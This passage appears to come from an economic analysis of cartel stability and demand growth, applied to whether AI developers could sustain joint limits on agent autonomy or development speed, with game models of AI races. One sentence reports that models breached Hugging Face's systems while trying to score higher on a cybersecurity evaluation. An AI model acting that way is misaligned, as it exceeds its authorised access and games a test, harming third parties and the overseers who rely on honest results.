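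With seven years and two measures of demand, a match between demand and price wars is not hard to find. A small harvest supposedly prevented a price war in 1883, but the harvest was much smaller in 1881, when there was a war. Rotemberg and Saloner explain that war by the ice on the lakes instead. Wars also began around January, well before anyone knew how late the lakes would open. Rotemberg and Saloner's explanation is that the railways could guess from the thickness of the ice. A railway that expected a price war in spring had less to lose by cutting its price at once, and customers with room to store grain would otherwise wait for the cheaper rates.

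Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, returned to the weekly data and found some support for Green and Porter's theory instead. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he found that unexpected shocks to demand set off the price wars. He looked for Rotemberg and Saloner's effect in periods when demand was high but likely to fall, and found no sign that seasonal or cyclical demand affected prices. He also found little evidence that wars began after suspicious changes in a railway's market share, such as when it had carried far more than usual.

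Mariuzzo and Walsh used futures prices to get a better measure of what the railways expected. A futures price is a price agreed now for goods delivered later, so the gap between the price of corn in Chicago and its futures price in New York indicates what traders thought transport would cost. The gap between the futures price and the later market price shows how wrong the traders were. In weeks when the cartel held together, its margins followed expected demand as Haltiwanger and Harrington predict. The cartel broke down after unexpected changes in New York grain prices.

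These findings are compatible, because Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory is about prices while a cartel is working and Green and Porter's is about its breakdowns. The findings do conflict with Ellison's on whether predictable demand mattered, and the futures prices are a good reason to prefer the later study on that point. Neither study supports Rotemberg and Saloner's explanation of the price wars, although Rotemberg and Saloner had treated this cartel as one of their best cases.

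### Margins across manufacturing

A single cartel may be unusual, so Rotemberg and Saloner also compared 20 American manufacturing industries between 1947 and 1978. They used another economist's estimates of whether wages rose relative to the price of an industry's product when employment was above its trend. They took such a rise as a sign that firms were probably cutting prices relative to costs when demand was strong.

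Seven of the ten more concentrated industries showed this pattern, compared with three of the ten less concentrated ones. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, or 4% without three industries where the relationship was close to zero. The pattern is weaker among the four most concentrated industries, where motor vehicles and rubber fit it but tobacco and paper go strongly the other way. Rotemberg and Saloner do not regard this as a contradiction, because an industry with only one seller would always charge the monopoly price. They acknowledge that changes in technology could also make wages and employment rise together.

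Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen (1987), in *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, tested both Green and Porter's theory and Rotemberg and Saloner's on a panel of American manufacturing industries. They looked at the largest price falls in concentrated industries and found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. Concentrated industries that made standardised products had higher margins than unconcentrated ones, but their margins were closer to those of firms competing on output in a single period than to a monopolist's, so there may not have been much collusion to break down.

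One result did favour Rotemberg and Saloner, in that industries with high margins had more countercyclical prices than the rest. But prices in those industries also adjusted gradually, and Domowitz and colleagues thought something other than collusion might explain why those prices moved so little. The cement figures have the same weakness, because a price that firms are slow to change looks much like one they have lowered, relative to costs, to keep a rival from cheating.

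### When firms expect demand to change

Haltiwanger and Harrington's model allows a cleaner test because it implies that firms facing the same demand today will charge more if they expect demand to rise.

Petrol stations behave as the models say. Borenstein and Shepard (1996), in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, studied 43 American cities over 72 months. After controlling for current demand and costs, they found that retail margins were higher when the next month's demand was expected to be higher. In an earlier version with 59 cities, Borenstein and Shepard (1993) estimated that today's margin was about 3.7% higher when expected demand for the next month was 10% higher, and about 3.7% lower when the expected wholesale price was 10% higher.

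The wholesale result helps to rule out the simpler explanation that stations were only managing the fuel in their tanks. If they had been, they would have charged more when they expected the next delivery to cost more, because each gallon they already held would have become more valuable. Instead, their margins fell. That is consistent with collusion, because higher costs next month mean less profit to lose in a price war.

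Rosenbaum and Yang, in *The Effects Of The Business Cycle On Oligopoly Coordination*, tested the same prediction on the American aluminium industry and also found that prices and margins rose with expected future demand. Aluminium has little in common with petrol retailing, so the agreement between the two studies is some evidence that the pattern is not specific to one industry.

The effect is easy to find in the petrol market because stations post their prices on large signs, rivals can respond within a day, and a month is a long time to be in a price war. In an industry where firms need a year to notice and answer a deviation, next month's demand would hardly matter, and firms would have to forecast much further ahead. The petrol study does not test whether firms give these longer-range forecasts the same weight.

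Khan and Strathearn looked for the effect across the whole American economy. They extended Haltiwanger and Harrington's model to include an authority that investigates cartels and imposes a fine of unpredictable size. During an expansion, firms expect more future profit from a cartel and will accept a greater risk of being fined, so more cartels should form and fewer should collapse. If the authority investigates equally hard at all times, it should also discover more cartels during expansions.

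Khan and Strathearn found that between 1970 and 2016, the US Department of Justice filed about 6% more antitrust cases when corporate profits rose by 1% relative to the size of the economy. This estimate allows for how intensively the department was monitoring and for its programme of leniency towards firms that confess. Profits are an awkward measure of demand because successful collusion raises them, but using the official dates of American recessions instead gave a similar result.

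It is less certain that filings measure collusion. A case may reach court years after the conduct it concerns, and an economic expansion might expose cartels without creating any. Khan and Strathearn cite a study by García Galindo and colleagues, which found that European cartels were more likely both to form and to break up when the economy was growing. The break-ups contradict Khan and Strathearn's model. Evidence from Finnish manufacturing between 1951 and 1990 fits it better. When economic growth was unexpectedly strong, cartels were more likely to form and existing ones were more likely to continue.

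### Growing industries and known cartels

Business cycles last only a few years, so comparisons between growing and declining industries are more relevant to lasting growth. Economists who have made these comparisons disagree. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues cite three studies and call the evidence mixed.

Peter Asch and Joseph Seneca concluded in 1975 that slow-growing firms have more incentive to collude than fast-growing ones. Andrew Dick found in 1996 that Webb-Pomerene cartels, which American exporters could form under an exemption from antitrust law, were more common in growing industries. George Symeonidis reported in 2003 that collusion was more sustainable in markets with moderate growth than in stagnant, declining or rapidly growing ones.

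Collusion may have caused the slow growth that Asch and Seneca found, rather than the reverse, because firms collude by holding back output. Slow growth may also make firms want to collude without making them better able to keep an agreement. The incentive constraint concerns only whether they can keep one, and managers of a struggling firm may try an agreement that soon fails.

Symeonidis's pattern is what the theory predicts if rapid growth attracts new firms or outpaces capacity, but it does not show which of these explanations is right. Also, what counts as rapid growth in an established industry is far less than the doubling or tripling of a new one.

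All such comparisons depend on which cartels economists know about. Most known cartels operated legally, confessed or got caught, and a cartel that works smoothly may do none of these. Suppose that cartel members are more likely to quarrel and report one another when their market is shrinking. Known cartels would then come disproportionately from declining industries, and a researcher might conclude that decline encourages collusion even though it breaks cartels up. Legal cartels avoid this problem, but they could write down their rules and hire someone like Fink to run them. Purely tacit collusion, the kind that most resembles unspoken restraint among AI developers, seldom leaves any record.

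Researchers can also misjudge when a cartel has ended. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues quote a survey by Levenstein and Suslow, who found that cartels typically form, last for a time, appear to break down and then form again. Some of these apparent breakdowns may be punishments that restored collusion.

### Growth in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers know whether a market is growing and whether the sellers are colluding. In *Collusion in growing and shrinking markets*, Abbink and Brandts (2009) had pairs of subjects act as competing firms that set prices. Demand grew at a constant rate in one version and shrank along the same path in reverse in the other. Both versions therefore offered the same total profit and differed only in the order of the good and bad rounds.

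They also removed a common difficulty in pricing experiments, that subjects may fail to collude because they can't work out which price to aim for. Their buyers wanted a fixed number of units at any price up to a limit and none above it, so the best joint price was obviously that limit, however large the market.

Abbink and Brandts found significantly more collusion when demand was shrinking, whereas the theory predicts more when demand is growing. They conjecture that the prospect of rapidly declining profits discouraged the subjects from undercutting each other.

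One possible explanation is that the best rounds in a shrinking market come first, so a pair that begins with a price war loses them for good. In a growing market, a subject can undercut the other early on, when little is at stake, and hope that they will cooperate before the large rounds arrive. The incentive constraint does not allow for this possibility because it assumes that punishment is certain and permanent.

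The ending may also have mattered. A sequence that can run in reverse must have a last round, and people tend to stop cooperating when they know the end is near. As our own illustration, suppose demand grows by 20% a round for ten rounds, or follows the same path in reverse. The last two rounds hold 36% of the available profit in the growing market but only 8% in the shrinking one. Pairs that cooperated until the last two rounds would lose a far larger share of the available profit in the growing market, even if they behaved identically in both. But late defection could not explain weaker collusion in the early rounds, where growth still makes the future larger relative to the present. If the subjects colluded less from the start, the theory leaves out something about how people respond to growth.

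Kloosterman (2019), in *Cooperation in stochastic games*, tested the role of expectations in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end, in which chance changed the game from one round to the next. In theory, whether cooperation could survive depended partly on which games the subjects expected to face later. Once they had enough experience, subjects cooperated more in the versions where the theory predicts that expectations support cooperation.

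Within each version, the subjects did not follow the theory closely. When chance produced a game in which cooperation was no longer an equilibrium, subjects who had been cooperating tended to continue. Their earlier choices influenced them more than the equilibrium prediction for the current round. If firms behave similarly, established restraint might survive a sudden boom that should end it in theory, and firms that are already competing might keep competing after growth has made restraint possible.

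Field evidence best supports Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory over periods of a month or a season. For growth that lasts years, the only evidence is samples of known cartels, which give conflicting results, and an experiment that contradicts the prediction. The claim that sustained growth helps firms sustain collusion therefore still rests mainly on the arithmetic of the incentive constraint.

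## What are cheating and punishment when the agreement limits the autonomy of AI agents?

Prices are easy to compare. If a cartel has agreed to charge 100 and one member charges 95, the others know that it has cheated. Autonomy has no standard unit, so developers who wanted to limit it together would first need to agree on what counts as autonomy.

### What developers would restrain

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. Its scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

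| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent gets stuck or needs permission for a consequential action |
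| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can take a model that could finish a task alone and make it consult the user before each step. Developers could therefore limit autonomy without building weaker models, and a developer that wanted to cheat might not have to invent anything.

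Some products are already at the top of the scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents on sale at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents, which use websites on the user's behalf, operated at levels 4 and 5, and business agents often reached levels 3 to 5 once a customer had set them up. ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser did not. It is too late for developers to agree not to sell level 5 agents. They could more plausibly agree to require approval for certain actions, such as moving money or deleting data.

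Users also decide how much autonomy an agent has in practice. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its coding agent Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. If so, a developer that raised the limit would at first attract only the customers who had already reached it, so its gain from deviating might be modest.

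### Small steps and large ones

A developer cheats by selling an agent with more autonomy than the agreement allows. It can do this gradually, by letting the agent run for longer, raising its spending limit or shortening the list of actions that need approval. If the temptation to cheat grew, developers could all relax these limits a little, as price-setting firms lower their price in a boom. Other limits are all-or-nothing, such as a ban on spending money without asking, and agreements on them can fail even when demand is low.

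Developers won't necessarily choose intermediate levels of autonomy just because the scale includes them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that choose how much of their work to automate, with the resulting lay-offs reducing demand for every firm's products. If firms can automate without adjustment costs, each further step adds the same amount to a firm's profit, so it automates either everything or nothing. A developer would have a similar reason to go straight to the highest level of autonomy if each step won it about as many customers as the last. It would stop earlier if the later steps brought more accidents or fewer new customers.

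### How rivals would find out

Developers advertise what their agents can do, so rivals would learn of a major public release within hours. Changes in how an agent behaves are harder to see. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 agents, using public documents and correspondence with the companies, and found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were largest for safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty.

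Sales to other businesses are even harder to monitor. Nearly all the agents in the index ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A developer could therefore limit its own agent's autonomy while selling the underlying model to companies that build more autonomous agents. Even the supplier may not know how autonomous those agents are. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same task, and it cannot see whether a person later reviews the results. Such sales resemble the secret discounts that railways could give customers in the 1880s.

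In Green and Porter's model, firms notice when their own sales or prices fall. But a firm that broke the agreement by selling a more autonomous agent might not lower its rivals' sales or prices. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied daily use of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of them. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, its use rose quickly, but the use of comparable models did not drop. If the cheating firm mostly attracted new customers, its rivals could lose a large part of the market's growth without seeing their sales fall.

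Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. An evaluator would first let the agent attempt tasks alone, then gradually add help from a user until it reached a set success rate. The developer would need to renew the certificate whenever it changed the agent's tools or working environment. That could be a heavy burden for products that change often, but without some such check an agreement may limit only the autonomy that developers announce. Anthropic has made verification a condition of a related restraint, and Lawfare quotes the company as expecting to slow or pause frontier development if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner".

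### Would the punishment hurt?

The punishment is that the other developers also release agents with more autonomy. Nobody has to organise this, because each developer would want to win back its customers. The punishment would probably last longer than a price war, because a cartel can raise its price again next month, whereas a developer that withdrew a feature would upset customers who had built their work around it.

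A more basic difference from a cartel is that developers might earn more without the agreement, because autonomous agents are worth more to many buyers. Price-fixing firms always earn more together than they would by competing, so a return to competition punishes them. If developers would earn more by all selling autonomous agents, their reason for restraint has to be avoiding harm, and the threat of universal deployment deters a developer only if it would lose more from that harm than it would earn from the extra sales.

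In our illustration, each firm earns 10 per unit of demand if all show restraint and 12 if all deploy more autonomous agents. Deployment also causes harm that costs each firm an expected 5 through compensation, lost trust or new regulation. At a demand of 1, punishment therefore leaves each firm with 7 instead of 10, a loss of 3. How this loss changes as demand grows depends on whether the harm grows too.

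| Demand | Profit under restraint | Profit if all deploy, harm fixed at 5 | Loss from punishment | Profit if all deploy, harm of 5 per unit | Loss from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | 31 | −1 | 21 | 9 |

If the harm is fixed, growth removes the deterrent. Once demand passes 2.5, the firms would all rather deploy, so restraint ends even if nobody cheats. It can end earlier if the firms know when demand will reach 2.5. A firm then has nothing to lose by deviating just before that point, so restraint fails in that period, then in the one before it, and so on back to the present, as it does before any known end. If the harm grows in proportion to demand, the loss from punishment stays at 3 per unit, and expected growth strengthens restraint as it does in a price cartel.

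Some harms from AI agents are fixed, and others grow with demand. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its models breached the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A pause like that harms a developer about as much however many customers it has. Mistakes in customers' work, such as deleted files or wrong payments, should increase with use. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its models took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a constant share of those went wrong, the harm would be proportional to demand.

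But the share may not stay constant. The firms in our example are better off with restraint than with universal deployment only while the expected harm is above 2 per unit. As developers make agents more reliable, the harm per unit could fall below that level even as the total rises. Growth would then weaken the deterrent much as it does when the harm is fixed. More ambitious uses could instead raise the harm per unit, since a mistake in a hospital or a bank does more damage than a mistake in a draft report.

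### Who pays for the harm

The answer also affects how tempting it is to deviate. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm that automates keeps all of its savings but bears only its own share of the lost demand. When there are few firms, that share is large enough to stop each from automating, so they need no agreement. With more firms, each automates even if all end up worse off.

Suppose the harm in our example is proportional to demand and a deviator takes the whole market for one period. If the discount factor times the growth factor, δ*g*, is 0.9, the loss of 3 per unit in every later period has a present value of 27. If the deviator pays for all the harm its agents cause, it gains 7*n* − 10 by deviating, so up to five firms can sustain restraint. If the harm is spread equally over the industry, perhaps because regulators respond to one firm's accident by restricting everyone, the gain is 12*n*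 − 15 and the limit falls to three firms. A price cartel with the same δ*g* could have ten members, because they would lose their entire profit in a price war.

Some developers may hold back to avoid harm to the public that they would never have to pay for. This can make a firm less likely to cheat, but it also makes its threat to retaliate less believable, because retaliating would add to the harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* comes close to publishing such a threat. OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible for safety, but they would make OpenAI's retaliation slower and milder than a cartel's.

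A firm might also stay restrained after others had deployed, if enough cautious customers preferred its product. In our example, with demand at 1, it would do so if it could earn more than 7 by staying restrained. A deviator would then face fewer competitors, which would weaken the punishment further.

### How long rivals take to respond

So far the other firms have responded after one period. Suppose they need *k* periods, because they must notice the deviation, build a comparable agent and test it. To isolate the effect of the delay, go back to the simple cartel model, in which a deviator takes the whole market until the others respond and earns nothing afterwards. If industry profit is π now and grows by the factor *g*, the firms keep to the restraint when

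$$\frac{\pi}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta g}\;\ge\;\pi\cdot\frac{1-(\delta g)^k}{1-\delta g},$$

provided that δ*g* is below 1. The left-hand side is a firm's share of the profit from lasting restraint, and the right-hand side is the whole industry's profit for *k* periods. The condition simplifies to

$$(\delta g)^k\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same condition for two firms in a market of constant size. At a δ*g* of 0.9, a delay of one period allows up to ten firms to sustain restraint, two periods allow up to five, and three periods allow up to three. With a delay of seven periods or more, even two firms cannot sustain it.

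Lasting demand growth can make up for a slow response. With δ at 0.8, five firms need no growth to sustain the agreement if rivals respond after one period, but they need growth of 16% per period if the response takes three. The growth has to continue after the rivals respond, because a surge that ends before then only adds to what the deviator earns while it has the market to itself.

Leading developers appear to catch up with one another's model capabilities quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median lead of about seven weeks since February 2024, although some models may have lost the lead to a newer model from the same company. According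 to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

A seven-week delay would hardly matter in the simple model, since about 70 firms could still sustain restraint if δ*g* is 0.9 per year. A rival with an equally capable model might respond even sooner, because it would only have to change how often its agent asks for approval. Careful safety testing would take longer, so the most cautious developers would probably respond last. But the figure of 70 also depends on customers leaving the deviator as soon as rivals offer something comparable, and customers may not leave that quickly.

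### Customers who stay

Switching costs make it harder for a firm that breaks the agreement to take its rivals' customers, but they also make it harder for the rivals to take them back. Padilla (1993), in *Revisiting Dynamic Duopoly with Consumer Switching Costs*, found that tacit collusion is harder to sustain with switching costs, because they weaken the harshest punishment that firms can impose. In a comment on that paper, Anderson, Kumar and Rajiv (2004) corrected Padilla's account of how the firms compete in some cases and reached the same conclusion about collusion. Neither version holds if buyers look ahead, and a company choosing an AI supplier has good reason to think about how it would leave.

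People who use chat assistants seem to switch easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users, most of them comfortable with technology, and found that 82.4% used at least two assistants and 52.9% used at least three. Among businesses, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, found that 81% were testing or using three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

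A company that uses several suppliers may still struggle to replace one of them. The same a16z survey found that switching costs were rising, which favored suppliers that had established themselves early. IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* explains that a company changing the model its agents run on has to test the new one extensively, because it may behave unexpectedly. Zapier, which sells software for connecting AI tools, polled 500 American executives and found that 89% believed they could switch between AI vendors, yet 47% said that ending AI services would disrupt key functions and another 27% were completely reliant on them. The executives may be overconfident, and Zapier benefits from worries about being tied to one vendor.

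Technical standards make it easier to switch agents. Twenty of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and nine let customers choose between models from different companies. But experience with a particular agent does not transfer as easily. Claude Code's users gave it more freedom as they got used to it. Someone who switches to another agent may go back to approving each action until they trust it, and benefit less from its autonomy at first.

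In our example, a deviator doesn't need to keep many extra customers to offset the punishment. It earns 10 per unit of demand under restraint and 7 after everyone has deployed, so it loses nothing from punishment if it keeps at least 43% more business than its equal share. In a market of five firms, that means holding 29% of the market instead of 20%.

Fast growth makes such a lead easier to win, because most future customers have not yet chosen a supplier. Suppose existing customers never switch and a deviator wins every new customer for one year. After that, all five firms sell autonomous agents and share later new customers equally. If the market grows by 10% a year, the deviator has 27% of customers when its rivals respond, and it earns slightly less than it would have under restraint. If the market doubles every year, it has 60% of customers at that point.

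| Size of the market (1 when the deviation begins) | Deviator's share | Deviator's profit | Its profit if restraint had lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 42 | 20 |
| 4 | 40% | 56 | 40 |
| 8 | 30% | 84 | 80 |
| 16 | 25% | 140 | 160 |

Further growth then reduces the deviator's lead. By the time the market reaches 16 times its original size, the deviator earns less than it would have under restraint. If growth had stopped at 4 times the original size, the deviator would have kept 40% of the market and stayed ahead permanently.

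The dilution depends on newcomers ignoring who was first. A deviator that had built a reputation or useful data might keep attracting more than its share of them, and in this example it would stay ahead permanently if it won 29% or more of newcomers. Fradkin's data show that demand for a model can persist without an obvious technical lead. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular on OpenRouter than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more than twice as much per unit of text submitted and scored 60% on a coding test against Gemini's 73%. Fradkin could not tell whether this was because Claude had strengths that the test missed, a better-known brand or closer links with popular coding tools. Rivals could match technical strengths by improving their models, but they would need longer to overcome a brand or links with coding tools.

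## What do game models of AI development say about growth and patience?

Members of a price cartel avoid undercutting each other because a price war would cost them money. AI developers may have a further reason for restraint, because developing too fast could cause a disaster that puts all of them out of business. Fudenberg and Koh studied when this shared danger is enough to make two competing firms slow down. Their firms choose how quickly to make AI more capable, rather than how much autonomy to sell, but they face the same temptation to move ahead while a rival holds back.

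### A race against safety

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). A safety threshold, which stands for the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed *g* that the firms cannot change. Here *g* measures safety progress, not demand growth.

There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard stays constant or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one of them was above the threshold.

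Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's improves. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both go at full speed, each firm's profit grows at the rate α−β. The firms discount future profit at a rate *r*, which must exceed α−β for the value of endless racing to be finite.

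Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing. When racing, both firms always go at full speed. When pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance at speed *g*, so they never pass it. If one firm is ahead, the other goes at full speed to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait.

Suppose the firms are level at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. Per unit of current profit, pacing or racing forever is worth

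$$\text{pacing: }\;\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}\qquad\text{racing: }\;\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

$$\lambda\;\ge\;(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The left-hand side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If the hazard rises as the leader gets further above the threshold, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

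In our illustration, α is 0.5, β is 0.3, *r* is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, all per year. We express values as multiples of current annual profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 15% a year | 5 | 4 | Racing and pacing |
| 30% a year | 5 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

Here, the firms will pace only if the hazard is at least 10%. Below that, each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At 15%, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race. A leader that slowed down alone would give up profit growth of (1−*g*)α, or 25% a year, because its rival would not slow down in return. Above a hazard of 25%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

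The starting point also matters. Firms already above the threshold must pause until safety catches up, and during the pause their profits don't grow and the danger continues. We calculate that at a hazard of 15%, they would pause for up to a year, but would keep racing if catching up would take longer.

These firms care only about their own profits, yet a large enough shared danger can restrain them. At low hazards, restraint fails for a different reason than a cartel does. Each firm sees its rival speed up and can respond at once, so neither ever has the market to itself. With responses that fast, any number of firms could sustain a price cartel, because they always earn more by colluding than by competing. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms may earn more by racing, and then the threat of a race does not deter them.

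### Growth that firms cause and growth that arrives anyway

The growth rate α−β offsets part of the discount rate, as growing demand does in a cartel. But firms get all of this growth if they race and only the fraction *g* of it if they pace. A higher α−β therefore makes racing more attractive relative to pacing, and firms need a higher hazard before they will pace.

Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to the firms' speed, for instance because customers find new uses for the AI they already have. Fudenberg and Koh leave this out, but we can add it by replacing *r* with *r*−*m*, where *m* is the rate at which demand grows whatever the firms do.

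When the hazard is constant, *r* cancels out of the condition, so neither patience nor outside growth affects whether the firms can pace. When the hazard rises with the distance above safety, Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours pacing, because the worst dangers of a race come late and patient firms give them more weight. Outside growth must then favour pacing too.

We also calculated the next table ourselves, using the same values of α, β, *r* and *g* as before. The hazard now starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points for each unit of capability above the threshold, where one unit is a year's progress at full speed.

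| Source of extra growth | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Can the firms pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 5.10 | No |
| Demand grows by 5% a year on its own | 6.67 | 6.27 | Yes |
| Each firm's own progress raises its profit faster (α rises to 0.55) | 5.71 | 6.27 | No |

In the two cases with extra growth, racing firms' profits grow at 25% a year instead of 20%, so racing is worth the same in both. Pacing firms receive all of the outside growth but, because they advance at half speed, only half of the growth from capability. The extra 5 points can therefore make pacing possible if they come from outside, or put it further out of reach if they come from capability.

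The cartel result that lasting growth has the same effect as patience applies only to growth the firms don't cause themselves. A firm that undercuts its rivals takes their customers but does not make the market grow faster, whereas an AI developer that defects may do both.

### Internal models that rivals cannot see

Developers often have stronger models than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh added a lag before a new model becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly goes to full speed can build up a lead for the whole lag before its rival responds. Both firms then race at the same speed, so the rival never closes the gap.

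In the middle range of hazards, the firms can pace only if the lag is below some limit. With our earlier figures and a constant hazard of 15%, we calculate a limit of about 22 months. At a hazard of 11%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is four months. If the hazard is below this range, the firms cannot pace however short the lag is, and if it is above (1−*g*)α, they can pace with a lag of any length.

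With a lag, growth matters even if the hazard is constant. At 15%, outside growth of 5% a year extends the limit from 22 months to 28, much as growth offsets slow responses in a cartel. Raising α to 0.55 cuts the limit to 12 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking a developer's internal progress. They would need the kind of access that Amodei has promised.

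### When a firm can stop only once

In this model, a firm that pauses can start again at any time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that stopping is permanent. In that paper, the danger comes only from developing new technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If they can observe each other perfectly, they stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows the other will see it and follow. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

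In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms stop improving their technology sooner when the market is larger. Two firms compete on output, and better technology lowers their cost per unit, which starts at 1. The hazard is 50% per period. If the most any buyer would pay is 5, progress at first raises a firm's profit at a rate of 100%, so both firms continue until their cost has fallen to about 0.56. If buyers would pay up to 9, the firms already earn large margins, so progress raises profit at a rate of only 50% and they stop at once.

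Rotemberg and Saloner's booms are temporary, but this market is permanently large, so a disaster would destroy more profit. In Fudenberg and Koh's formula, though, demand affects where the firms stop only through buyers' willingness to pay. Twice as many buyers would double both the gain from progress and the profit at risk, so the firms would stop at the same point.

### Races in which nobody can retaliate

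Other economists treat AI development as a contest in which each firm chooses once. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Firms put more of their resources into speed when there are more of them in the race.

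When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve AGI even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster would harm a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. If a firm could convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals would slow down too, and all of them could end up better off.

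The model doesn't include market growth, which would probably give each firm more to spend. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI closer. They can also make development safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm can then fund more safety work, but above that number they can make it more dangerous.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that a greater shared danger does nothing to deter firms from racing. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates the payoffs behind this result. The leader pays the cost of entering and gets most of the prize, while the follower gets the rest. Both suffer the same loss if the technology proves unsafe, so the loss does not affect a firm's choice between leading and following.

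Suppose, as our own illustration, that entry costs 1, the technology is safe with a probability of 0.8, the leader gets 90% of the prize, and a disaster costs each firm 10. A firm does better by leading than following once the prize exceeds 1.56, but the leader expects to lose money unless the prize is at least 4.17. If a disaster costs each firm 20, the leader needs a prize of 6.94 to break even, but firms still race once the prize exceeds 1.56. Growth is dangerous in this model because it raises the prize until firms start to race.

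Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about the danger because they make different assumptions about what a firm achieves by holding back. In Tan's model, if one firm holds back, its rival goes ahead and the danger remains. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid the danger by slowing down together, and each slows down because the other does.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the reasons for racing. Each of *N* labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research. The first to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a disaster at any lab destroys the value of all of them. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the total disaster hazard by at least

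$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is now the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only *r*. With three labs, Gan's figures are 8.3 percentage points for a lab deciding alone and 0.25 for the group. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. Gan chose κ to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so these figures describe a scenario and are not measurements.

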